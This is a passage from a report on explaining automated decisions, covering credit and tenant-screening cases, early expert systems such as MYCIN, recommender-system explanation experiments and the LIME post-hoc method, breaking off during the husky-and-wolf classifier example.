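# Explaining algorithmic decisions as a route to transparency

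## What it means to explain an automated decision

Organisations now use software to make or advise on many decisions. Lenders use it to score applicants and landlords use it to screen tenants, but the people affected can seldom follow the calculation. One proposed remedy is to attach an explanation to each outcome. The aim is to increase transparency, the degree to which an observer can find out how a system reaches its outcomes. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) traces the proposal to the early expert systems, programs whose explanations often amounted to a log of the rules behind a piece of advice.

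The question arose in Austria when a mobile telephone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator said she was not creditworthy enough, relying on an automated assessment by a credit-scoring firm, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked why. Richard de la Tour (2024), an adviser to the European Union's Court of Justice, reports in his opinion on the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that the firm disclosed very little, and that what it disclosed showed a particularly high credit rating. The profile it had actually generated gave her no creditworthiness at all. The information CK received therefore apparently did not explain the calculation that led to the refusal.

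The Guardian's *She didn’t get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024) describes how Mary Louis, a security guard in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a good reference from her landlord of 17 years. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a score of 324, and she needed 443. The company's 11-page report didn't explain how it had calculated the score, and she had no way to appeal. The management company told her that the software had turned her down, but according to the report, the management company had set the minimum score. A full explanation of her refusal would therefore have to cover both the score and the threshold, which people had chosen.

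### Complexity and secrecy

A model is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Sometimes the calculation is too big to follow. A rule that uses two yes/no facts about an applicant has four possible cases, but one that uses thirty has more than a billion. Current credit models go well beyond that. PYMNTS reported in *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) that the lender Affirm has begun to assess customers at US checkouts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Engineers can inspect every number in such a network without learning why it declined somebody.

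In other cases the formula might be short enough to fit on a page, but its owner keeps it secret. Credit bureaus have long claimed trade secrecy, though that defence has weakened lately. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the court rejected the credit bureau's blanket claim and held that it must explain how it weighs each type of data.

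Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but disclosure will not make a transformer simple. From outside, the two problems look much the same. Louis could not have told from her rejection email whether SafeRent was unwilling or unable to explain her score, and her lawyer told The Guardian that even landlords did not know the details. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) adds a further form of opacity, technical illiteracy, which lies in the observer. Whether people understand the explanations they receive is discussed below.

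### Who is asking

How opaque a system is depends on who is trying to understand it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system, from the people who build it to the people whose data went into it. Three of these roles matter most for explanations, and the people in them want different things.

One audience for an explanation is the person the software advises, such as a doctor with a suggested diagnosis, a loan officer with a risk score, or a shopper with a list of recommendations. Software that advises a person who makes the final decision is called a decision support system. Recommender systems and expert systems are both examples. The person advised mainly wants to know whether to follow the advice this time.

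The decision subject is the person a decision is about, such as CK or Louis. Tomsett and colleagues suppose that decision subjects ask why out of curiosity, or to challenge or change the decision. A person who thinks the decision was wrong wants contestability, the ability to show that it was wrong and have it reversed. If she accepts the decision, she wants recourse, which means changing her own circumstances to get a different decision next time. Both require her to know that a machine was involved, but people are often unaware of AI use that affects their rights, as the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

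Interviews with people in this position suggest that they ask about more than which input led to the decision. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) recruited 24 people from a job agency and from an apartment complex where mainly retirees live. Each heard about either an algorithm that predicts employment or a health wristband for elderly care, asked whatever they liked, and then decided whether they would adopt it. Those who saw high risks asked what the institution intended by deploying the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. The study was small and concerned imagined adoption rather than real refusals, but it is a reason not to assume that people want a list of inputs.

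An outside examiner, such as a regulator, an auditor, a court or sometimes a defendant's lawyer, usually cares about a pattern across many outcomes. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, PYMNTS reported in *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A proxy is a fact that looks neutral but tracks something like race, and no single refusal would expose one. Louis's lawsuit also concerned a pattern across applicants. It claimed that the scores had an unlawful disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*. SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing.

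An explanation that helps one observer can bother another. For example, Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about an applicant gaming a system they understand well.

### A lender small enough to check by hand

A hypothetical example makes the remaining distinctions easier to see. A lender checks whether an applicant has a stable job (J) and whether she has a clean payment record (R), then looks up her score, f(J,R). It approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more.

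| Stable job (J) | Clean payment record (R) | Score f(J,R) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (0) | No (0) | 0.2 | Refuse |
| Yes (1) | No (0) | 0.3 | Refuse |
| No (0) | Yes (1) | 0.4 | Refuse |
| Yes (1) | Yes (1) | 0.9 | Approve |

The applicant to keep in mind has a stable job but has missed payments. She scores 0.3 and the lender refuses her.

An explanation of an outcome describes how the facts of the case led the system to that result. An applicant might be told, "We refused you because of your missed payments. With the same job and a clean record you would have scored 0.9, and we would have approved you." Similarly, in their review of 217 studies of advice-giving systems, Nunes and Jannach count only explanations that bear on a specific decision and exclude software that merely supplies background knowledge about the subject.

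Three other things pass for explanations and are worth keeping apart from them. The lender could publish its code. In this case the whole model fits in one line:

f(J,R) = 0.2 + 0.1J + 0.2R + 0.4JR

An algorithm's code can be a complete and accurate account of a decision, but most applicants would learn nothing from it. The Court of Justice of the European Union took the same view in CK's case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, but that it could be appropriate to tell a person how far different data about her would have changed the result. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, arguing that she could not understand and challenge her profile without it. Code is a poor explanation for a customer, but it may be what an examiner needs.

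The lender could also describe its system in general terms: "We consider employment and payment history, and we approve scores of 0.5 or more." That description applies to every applicant, so it does not explain why this one was refused.

Or it could justify the refusal by reasons that the system did not use. Suppose a manager tells the applicant that people with heavy debts often default. That may be a good reason to turn her down, but the model has no input for debt, so debt did not affect her score of 0.3. Such a justification bears on whether the refusal was acceptable but doesn't explain how it came about. Because it sounds like an explanation, the applicant cannot easily tell the difference.

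### After the fact or built in, one case or all of them

The four-row table is an interpretable model because its rule, "approve only people who have both", is simple enough for a person to read in full and apply by hand. When a model is too large to read, a separate procedure can explain an output after the model has produced it. This is called a post-hoc explanation. It may be a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it pushed the output up or down, or a counterfactual explanation, which names a small change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome, like the sentence about the 0.9 above.

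Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguished two questions, "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?", and used "transparency" only for the answer to the first. Much of the technical literature follows that usage. This report uses the word more broadly, which leaves open the disputed question of whether post-hoc explanations can contribute to transparency. Lipton also warned that the division is not absolute, but the two approaches do differ in what they attempt to explain. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), post-hoc explanations are meant to show how a model behaved and why, not how it functions.

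Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), among other works, sorts methods this way. A local explanation that is true for one person can mislead another. The invented lender could truthfully tell the applicant with the stable job, "A clean record would have got you approved." Her neighbour has missed payments and has no stable job. A clean record would raise his score only from 0.2 to 0.4, and the lender would still refuse him.

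The same table shows a problem with putting a number on each input's importance. A stable job adds 0.1 to the score of a person with missed payments and 0.5 to the score of a person with a clean record, so no single figure describes how much the job matters.

### From explanation to transparency

The argument that explanations make a system transparent in a worthwhile sense depends on three conditions: the explanation is true to the model, the observer understands it, and the observer can do something better because of it. Any of these can fail while the others hold. Earlier papers cover parts of this argument. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) addresses the first two conditions in its conclusion, which calls for a simplified model that fits the black box and that its intended users can easily understand. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware*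 (2023) addresses the last two by summarising two models in which information leads to understanding, and understanding then serves whatever the person wanted.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed. CK's case looks like a failure of faithfulness, though the fault may have lain with the firm and not with any explanation method. Explanation methods have trouble too. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) concludes that there are few success stories of consistently faithful post-hoc explanations, and faithfulness can vary with the task and the model. An unfaithful explanation is arguably worse than none when the person receiving it understands it and can act on it. If the invented lender wrongly blamed the applicant's job, she would understand at once, perhaps spend a year finding a steadier one, and then get the same 0.3 when she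 reapplied.

People can fail to understand an explanation even when every word is accurate. The people whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed could ask a researcher questions and hear the answers explained aloud, which is far more than a refused customer normally gets. They grew more confident in their decisions, but they had trouble finding information and judging how well they had understood it, and some tried to leave the understanding to somebody else. Confidence is therefore a bad measure of understanding. Part of the trouble can be that the inputs themselves are unclear. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) draws on earlier studies to argue that people want to know what an input means and how it was measured, as well as what the model did with it. For example, an applicant who reads "clean payment record" may not know whether a late phone bill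 counts or how many years back the lender looks.

What counts as doing something better depends on the observer. A person advised by a system does better by taking good advice and rejecting bad, which avoids overreliance (following the system's advice when it is wrong). A decision subject does better by getting recourse or challenging the decision successfully, and an examiner by finding a fault and getting it fixed. Louis's story suggests that the earlier links can be of little use without this one. "I knew my credit wasn’t good," she told The Guardian. She had a fair idea of what had counted against her, but she thought the system had missed the thing that mattered, her long record of paying rent, and she had nobody to tell.

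People who accept this still disagree about what to build and what to demand. Some designers of decision support systems hold that showing reasons alongside each piece of advice makes a system transparent to its users. Many machine learning researchers would keep complex models as they are because they think a separate procedure can explain the outputs afterwards. Others reply that important decisions call for models that people can read directly. On a legal and moral view, people have a right to an explanation from an institution that makes decisions about them, whatever technology it chose. Some critics think that explaining single decisions is the wrong kind of transparency, because the worst faults show up only across many outcomes or in how an institution uses the system.

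## The view that showing reasons with advice makes a system transparent

People who build decision support systems have a practical reason for wanting explanations, because somebody else has to act on the software's advice and answer for the result. One of the papers reviewed by Nunes and Jannach argues that such a user must be able to explain the decision because she "bears the ultimate responsibility for action". A doctor who can't see why a program suggests a drug can obey it or ignore it, and either way her own knowledge is wasted. If she sees the reasons, she can compare them with what she knows about the patient and may notice that the program has left something out.

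On this view, a system is transparent if it gives users the real reasons for each piece of advice in terms they can judge, even if they don't understand the whole program. Researchers first tried this with expert systems and later with recommender systems, where the reasons were harder to extract.

### Reading the rules back

The best-known early attempt was MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s. Wallis and Shortliffe describe its task as helping to choose antimicrobial drugs for patients with meningitis or bacteria in the blood. It used several hundred if-then rules. One rule was roughly that if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules with conclusions about identity, then tried to establish their conditions by using other rules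 or asking the doctor, so every question it asked came from a rule.

This made explanations easy to produce. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the project's own history, reports that Shortliffe had already added a debugging command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. At the weekly meetings, the group realised that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question. They attached English phrases to the program's clinical terms and functions, and the program assembled the phrases into sentences.

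A doctor who didn't see the point of a question about oxygen could now type WHY and read the *Bacteroides* rule. Typing WHY again took her up a level, to the larger goal that the rule served. HOW went in the other direction, listing the rules that had led to a conclusion, and she could then ask how the program had established each of their conditions. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued that experts and non-experts were more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions.

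In a trace of this kind, the sentence on the screen and the step in the calculation came from the same rule, so the explanation was almost guaranteed to be faithful. That faithfulness has been hard to match with later methods.

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* points out that WHY in MYCIN meant only "why do you want this information?" The program lacked the knowledge to handle any other meaning, so it could not tell a doctor why the rule itself was true.

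William Clancey's standard example was a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and teeth and can stain the teeth permanently, but the rule contained only the patient's age and the prohibition. A doctor who knows the reason can weigh stained teeth against a dangerous infection and may decide to break the rule, but can't tell from the trace alone whether the harm to the child would be cosmetic or fatal. Clancey's report *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that the rules compress an underlying model of disease and can be supported only by appealing to that model.

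He had learned this by trying to teach with the rules. His tutoring program, GUIDON, reused MYCIN's explanations, and *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* records his complete surprise at how little they helped students. The invented lender from the previous section would have the same problem. Its trace could accurately show that it approves only people with a stable job and a clean record, but the applicant would still not know why the lender treats a late payment three years ago as predictive.

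William Swartout's XPLAIN, published in 1983, tried to keep the reasons for its rules as well as the rules themselves. It advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in slightly too large a dose. An earlier program lowered the dose for patients with high blood calcium, but it could report only that it did so, not why. Swartout gave an automatic programmer facts about causes (high calcium makes the heart more excitable, and so does digitalis) and general principles of treatment (if a patient's condition adds to a drug's danger, give less of the drug). The automatic programmer derived the advice program from these and kept a record of the derivation. When a doctor asked why the calcium level mattered, the system used this record to explain that calcium and digitalis have the same effect on the heart and together may cause a fatal rhythm.

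That is a justification, but it differs from the one the lender's manager gave when he cited debts that had never been entered into the model. Swartout's reasons had helped to produce the program. Whether they were medically sound is a separate question, and Clancey came to doubt that any explanation of a rule could settle it. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues had thought of such an explanation as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) calls it a design rationale written after the fact, which helps people interpret and improve the rule later but does not prove it right.

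Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed experiments on systems that give reasons with their advice in *Explanations from Intelligent Systems*. They concluded that people consult explanations when the advice surprises them, when they want to learn, or when they lack knowledge they need for the task. People also consult explanations more when doing so takes less effort. Explanations that gave the grounds for a conclusion led to more trust than ones that only retraced the steps. Another study by Gregor, summarised by Nunes and Jannach, found that people opened explanations more often when they had to solve a problem together with the system, and that performance was better where they did.

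This is encouraging for the view. But if people open the explanation because the advice surprises them, they have little reason to open it when the advice is wrong but looks normal.

### Recommendations made from strangers' ratings

Rule-based systems became less common. Among the systems Nunes and Jannach reviewed, 33 from the 1990s used rules, compared with 11 from the 2000s. Machine learning took over much of the field, and a leading method in recommender systems was collaborative filtering, which uses no rules about films or books.

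Collaborative filtering has three steps. The user rates some items. The system finds other people, her "neighbours", whose ratings resemble hers. Then it combines the neighbours' ratings of an item she hasn't seen into a prediction for her. A made-up example with four people shows the idea:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 1 | not seen |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Cleo | 4 | 2 | 5 |
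| Dev | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Ben and Cleo rate films much as Ann does, but Dev does not. If the system averages Ben's and Cleo's ratings of Film C, it predicts that Ann will give it 4.5. (Real systems use far more people and give more weight to those whose ratings are most like the user's.) The system has no information about whether Film C is funny, so its prediction is not based on the kind of reason a film critic would give.

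*Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2000) describes two models of explanation for such a case. A white-box explanation follows the three steps, so it might show Ann which of her ratings counted, who her neighbours are, and how they rated the film. She could then find errors, for instance that half the ratings under her name came from her children.

A black-box explanation leaves out the system's process, either because it is too complicated to convey or because the owner prefers not to reveal it. It may cite the system's past success, or evidence that the system never used, such as a film's awards. The researchers thought it legitimate to use such evidence because it can help a person decide whether to believe the prediction. However, the evidence does not faithfully describe how the system made that prediction. If Ann reads that Film C won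 a prize, she learns about the film but not why the system recommended it.

Their first experiment compared 21 explanations for one recommendation from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They disguised the film so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge of it. 78 users saw the recommendation with each explanation and rated how likely they were to go and see the film on a seven-point scale.

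| What accompanied the recommendation | Average answer (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of the neighbours' ratings, grouped into good, middling and bad | 5.25 |
| Statement that past predictions for the user had been 80% correct | 5.19 |
| No extra data | about 4.5 |
| Average rating by all users | 3.94 |

The winning bar chart is at least part of a white-box explanation, since it shows the third step. It beat the more elaborate displays. Some of those that relied on statistical terms such as correlation did worse than no explanation, as did the overall average. In the four-person example, the overall average for Film C would be 3.3, which is not the number the system used and makes the film look worse than the prediction for Ann does.

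The second-place explanation claimed 80% accuracy, but the researchers had no data behind that figure. The explanation was a mock-up, which is reasonable in a test of interfaces. It still scored almost as high as the winner, so an explanation didn't have to be true to do well on the scale.

The second experiment was a field trial that tested whether explanations help users make better choices. Users of MovieLens either got an explanation interface or went without, chose films as they normally would, and reported back on the ones they saw. The 210 participants filled out 743 of these short surveys. People liked the explanations, and 86% of the 97 who answered an exit survey wanted them added to the site. But the researchers could not measure any difference in the quality of the choices. The trial depended on people reporting their own cinema visits, so it might well have missed a modest benefit.

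### Promotion and informed choice

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, objected that the scale in the first experiment measured how well an explanation promoted a film. Users presumably care more about whether they'll be glad they saw it. Bilgic and Mooney therefore proposed judging an explanation by how accurately it lets a person predict her own later opinion of the item.

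They compared three kinds of explanation using LIBRA, a book recommender that draws on both the text describing each book and other readers' ratings. The keyword explanation listed the words in a book's description that had counted most towards recommending it, with the strength of each. The neighbour explanation was the bar chart that had done best in 2000. The influence explanation listed the books the user had rated earlier, with the effect of each on the new recommendation. The system calculated each effect by removing that book, recalculating the recommendation, and taking the difference.

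A participant rated some books, and LIBRA picked one for her. She rated that book from each explanation in turn, with the title and author hidden. Then she found out what the book was, read about it on Amazon (a stand-in for reading the book itself), and rated it again. An explanation counted as good if the rating she gave from it was close to her final rating. The experiment had 34 participants and covered 53 recommendations.

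On average, the keyword and influence explanations produced no gap, but the neighbour chart led people to overrate books by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. This is roughly what one should expect, because the system recommends books that the neighbours liked. A chart of their ratings for a recommended book will therefore nearly always look good, whether or not the book suits the person reading the chart.

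But an average gap of zero can be misleading. If one person overrates a book by two points and another underrates it by two, the average is zero even though both were badly informed. Bilgic and Mooney therefore also checked whether the first and second ratings rose and fell together, and found that they clearly did so only with the keyword explanation.

Informed choice still doesn't amount to transparency. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, separate seven aims that an explanation may serve:

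| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system arrives at its output |
| Scrutability | Give users a way to correct the system's mistakes |
| Trust | Make users more confident in the system |
| Effectiveness | Improve the choices that users make |
| Persuasiveness | Get users to want the item |
| Efficiency | Shorten the time a decision takes |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use |

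The aims can conflict. Persuasiveness can hurt effectiveness, and transparency may raise or lower trust, depending on what people think of the system's workings once they see them. An explanation can also be effective without being transparent. "It is a funny comedy" may be what a person needs to know, even if the system found the film by collaborative filtering and had no information about comedy.

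A language model can now write a sentence like that about any film from a plot summary, without access to the recommender's calculation, so black-box explanations take very little effort to produce. An experiment that asked people only whether they liked the sentence, or whether it made them want to see the film, would repeat the confusion that Bilgic and Mooney pointed out. The experimenters would also need to collect the second rating, and even a good result wouldn't show how the recommender chose the film.

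Tintarev and Masthoff also tested whether explanations work better when they mention what the particular user cares about. Participants first said which features mattered to them. They then saw randomly chosen items, good and bad, so that the quality of a recommendation algorithm could not affect the results. One group read a generic line (for films, whether the film was in a list of the most highly rated ones). Another read about features unrelated to their stated preferences, such as "On average other users rated this movie 4/5.0". The third read about the features they had picked, such as a favourite actor.

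Each person rated the item, experienced it and rated it again, on seven-point scales. Experiencing it meant reading Amazon reviews in the first three experiments and watching a short film in the fourth. The table gives the average size of the gap between the two ratings, where smaller is better, and how good people thought the explanation was.

| Experiment | Gap: generic line | Gap: general features | Gap: personal features | Liking: general features | Liking: personal features |
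|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films I (46 people) | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films II (33 people) | too few usable answers | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras (47 people) | 1.77 | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Short films, watched (48 people) | 1.09 | 1.78 | 1.69 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

Personal explanations were never significantly more effective than general ones, and for cameras they were significantly less effective. People still liked the personal ones better in the first three experiments, and the difference was significant for cameras and in the first film study.

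In the camera experiment, participants could decline to rate an item if they felt they had too little information. Those who read general features declined about 17% of ratings, compared with under 2% for those who read their own preferred features. So the personal explanations made people feel able to judge the camera, but their judgements were less accurate.

The fourth experiment complicates these findings. The generic line produced the smallest gap there, but people who read it declined to rate the film 29% of the time, and many of the rest gave middling answers. Somebody who always answers "4 out of 7" can never be off by more than three points, so cautious guesses can look like insight on this measure. The material was also unusual, since many of the short films were cartoons and the "favourite actor" line often named an unfamiliar voice actor. Still, the explanations made people more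 willing to give a rating. People declined about 36% of the time when they had only the title, but only about 16% of the time after reading any of the three explanations.

The camera experiment also failed to reproduce the inflated ratings that Bilgic and Mooney had found with bar charts. Tintarev and Masthoff expected a chart of reviewers' ratings to make participants overrate the cameras, but participants slightly underrated them. Some distrusted the charts, complaining that six reviewers were too few or that a product with no critics looked suspicious. The low ratings may reflect real scepticism. But the chart covered all reviewers rather than a user's neighbours, and participants gave their second rating after reading the Amazon reviews, which were overwhelmingly positive (326 good ratings against 25 bad). If those reviews inflated the second rating, overrating in the first would be hard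 to detect. Both studies can probably be right, and neither had people use the product.

### Whether people understood, and whether they trusted

Some designers openly aimed to promote products. Pu and Chen, in *Trust Building with Explanation Interfaces*, call the ability to convince users to buy an important goal of any recommender system in e-commerce. The usual shop interface gave a ranked list with a small "why" note beside each product. Pu and Chen instead put the best match at the top and grouped the alternatives under headings that stated a trade-off, along the lines of "these notebooks are cheaper and faster, but heavier".

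A shopper can learn from a heading like that what she would gain and give up, and it may remind her of a preference she hadn't thought to state. Pu and Chen report that the design increased people's trust in the interface and their intention to return, and saved them effort. The intention to return benefits the shop, but the saved effort is harder to interpret. A shopper who trusts the interface may spend less time checking its offers, which helps her only when they are good.

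Earlier evidence had suggested the same. Sinha and Swearingen studied five music recommenders in 2002. According to Pu and Chen's summary, they found that users like recommendations they perceive as transparent and feel more confident about them. However, a study that asks only whether recommendations seem transparent can't detect whether users understood them.

*The effects of transparency on trust...* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment with a system that recommended works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam based on properties such as artist, period and theme. Sixty people each used it to choose six artworks for a short talk about their taste. Nineteen of them saw a "why?" link under each recommendation, which listed the properties it shared with works they had already rated highly. Another 19 saw a percentage showing the system's confidence. The remaining 22 saw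 neither.

The "why" link made the system more transparent to the people who had it. They thought they understood the system better, and in the interviews they also described its workings more accurately. One person using the version without explanations wrongly believed that the system compared visitors with each other. Some people in the "why" group used what they had learned to steer the system. They had noticed that rating one piece of Asian art highly would bring them more Asian art, so they rated it a little lower to keep the selection varied. This is good evidence that an explanation can be true, understood and useful at once, though the stakes were low and the system was simple enough to be explained by a list of shared properties.

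People with the "why" link put more recommended works in their final six (a median of two, against one without it), but they did not trust the system significantly more or think it more competent. Ten of 19 would have let it choose for them on another occasion, about the same share as in the group without explanations (11 of 22). The percentages had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes. With only about twenty people in each group, the study could have missed a modest rise in trust. But the result suggests that a person can accept a recommendation because its reasons look sound without changing her opinion of the system, which is arguably how advice should work.

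The study by Cramer and colleagues has two weaknesses. Its main comparison excluded anyone in the "why" group who never used the link. This makes sense for measuring how the explanation affects people who read it, but many visitors to a real museum site would never click. The exclusion also means that the remaining "why" group may have been more curious to begin with. The second weakness is that people can accept a recommendation without choosing well, so the extra recommended works they chose could reflect either better information or successful promotion.

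The other finding is a problem for anyone who uses questionnaires to measure understanding. Among the 21 people whose interviews the researchers analysed, felt understanding and actual understanding were practically unrelated (a correlation of 0.005, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Across all 60 participants, those who felt they understood the system better also tended to be more willing to use it again (a correlation of 0.52). A company that wants people to return therefore has a motive to increase their feeling of understanding, which doesn't depend on the explanation being good.

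### What researchers built and how seldom they tested it

Standalone evaluations are rare in this field, so these experiments are probably not unlucky exceptions among many better ones. For their systematic review, Nunes and Jannach searched four databases in August 2016, found 1,209 papers and kept 217. Of these, 101 proposed a technique for producing explanations and 89 described a tool that included them. Only 22 were evaluations in their own right, and five dealt with foundations.

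Nunes and Jannach found that 40 of the 190 papers on techniques and tools, about a fifth, included an evaluation that went beyond a toy example. None of the papers from the 1980s did. Expert systems flourished in that decade and their makers built many explanation facilities, but in this collection they offered no evidence that the facilities helped anyone. Papers from 2010 onwards did better, but nearly two-thirds still had no such evaluation. Some had another main contribution, such as a new algorithm, and evaluated only that.

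Half of the user studies had 54 participants or fewer. Most found that explanations improved trust, satisfaction or perceived usefulness, or at least did no harm. Results varied most on whether people made better decisions. In one robotics study, explanations helped only when the robot performed poorly. In another experiment, they helped only when the correct answer was among the system's recommendations. Explanations mostly slowed people down because they had more to read. These findings call for some caution because Nunes and Jannach recorded researchers' stated conclusions and deliberately didn't question whether the data supported them. Their review also leaves out Bilgic and Mooney's experiment, which appeared at a workshop outside the four databases, although its before-and-after measure had become the second most common one in the user studies under review.

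Transparency was the purpose that papers named most often. The review distinguishes it from *perceived* transparency, since people may believe that information shows how a system works when it doesn't. The risk is greatest where designers generate the explanation separately from the calculation. Eleven of the approaches could in principle explain any system's output, whatever method produced it. Nunes and Jannach saw why this is attractive, since modern algorithms are complex and sometimes confidential, but they warned that such explanations may not reflect the real reasons and so can compromise transparency.

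The largest gap in the evidence concerns the view's original benefit, that a person who sees the reasons can catch a mistake. Nunes and Jannach's review lists scrutability, which means letting users tell the system it is wrong, and debugging, which means letting them discover that it has a defect, among the purposes of explanations. Some of the systems had one or the other as a stated aim, but none of the user studies in the review set out to test either.

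## The view that a complex model can be explained after it has decided

MYCIN's explanations came straight from its rules. A random forest, which may combine the answers of a thousand decision trees, has no single rule that explains its decision, and neither does a neural network. Researchers who still want to use such models rely on post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the model has decided.

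In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue that most real tasks need an accurate model, however complicated it has to be. For example, a short list of rules cannot cover the vocabulary needed to judge whether a sentence is favourable, and words such as "not" change the effect of the words around them. Insisting on a readable model often means accepting more mistakes, which also hurt people. A lender with a less accurate model refuses more applicants who would have repaid.

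On this view, people can learn how a model behaves without reading its internal workings. A model is a function, so anyone with access can give it an input, change the input slightly and see how the output changes. This works for any kind of model, so the approach is called model-agnostic. The explanation can also be local. A person can explain why a model classifies "This is not bad" as favourable without being able to explain how it classifies every other sentence.

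Ribeiro and colleagues also see practical advantages. An organisation can replace its model without teaching staff to read a new type of explanation, and can compare two very different models in the same format. It can also fit the explanation to the reader. They cite one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who worked through 29,050.

People who hold this view concede that a black box may be unacceptable, or even illegal, where the law or ethics requires an exact explanation. They would also choose a readable model if it were just as accurate, so they disagree with the defenders of readable models partly about how often a readable model is as accurate.

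### Asking about nearby cases

The same researchers put the idea into practice with LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which they introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It explains one output in four steps:

1. Perturb the input. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, each with some parts missing. It deletes words from a text or greys out patches of a photograph.
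2. Query the model. LIME runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. Weight by closeness. Copies that resemble the original count for more.
4. Fit a short linear model. LIME looks for a weighted sum of a few features that reproduces the recorded outputs as well as possible, especially for the close copies.

The weights in that sum are the explanation, which makes it a feature attribution. Formally, LIME looks for

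ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π<sub>x</sub>) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the complex model, x is the case, and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The best explanation has the lowest total. For linear explanations, the researchers used

L = Σ π<sub>x</sub>(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π<sub>x</sub>(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

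Each z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of the original the copy kept. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω rules out any explanation with more than K features, for example more than ten words.

The invented lender has only four possible cases, so a version of the calculation is easy to check. The applicant has a stable job and missed payments, and she scores 0.3. With only two yes/no facts, "removing" a fact means switching it to its opposite. Suppose that each switch cuts a case's weight to a third. The best-fitting sum is then

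g(J,R) = 0.125 + 0.2J + 0.5R

So, near this applicant, a stable job is worth about 0.2 and a clean record about 0.5. The result depends on how strongly the calculation favours close cases:

| Weight after each switch | Value of a stable job | Value of a clean record | Fitted score for the applicant (true score 0.3) | Fitted score for her opposite (true score 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
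| One third | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.625 |
| Almost nothing | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Her opposite is somebody with no stable job and a clean record. As the calculation concentrates on cases like hers, the sum fits her better and her opposite worse. In the bottom row, it is exactly right about her but would approve her opposite, whom the real model refuses. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this limitation of local explanations, claiming only that an explanation holds for cases close to the one being explained.

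"Why Should I Trust You?" reports a test of LIME, a method for explaining a model's individual predictions, on models simple enough that the features they used were known. These models classified book and DVD reviews, using at most ten features for any review. LIME found over 90% of those features on average. This is good evidence that the method can work, although nobody can run the same check on a model when the features it used are unknown.

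"Why Should I Trust You?" also describes cases where LIME is expected to fail. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", it is responding to the colour of the whole picture, which greying out patches won't reveal. A model's output can also change so abruptly around a case that no weighted sum fits. LIME can at least measure that poor fit and warn the user.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people discover a defect, using a classifier they had deliberately made bad. The user studies in Nunes and Jannach's review had not tested this.

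A classifier was trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

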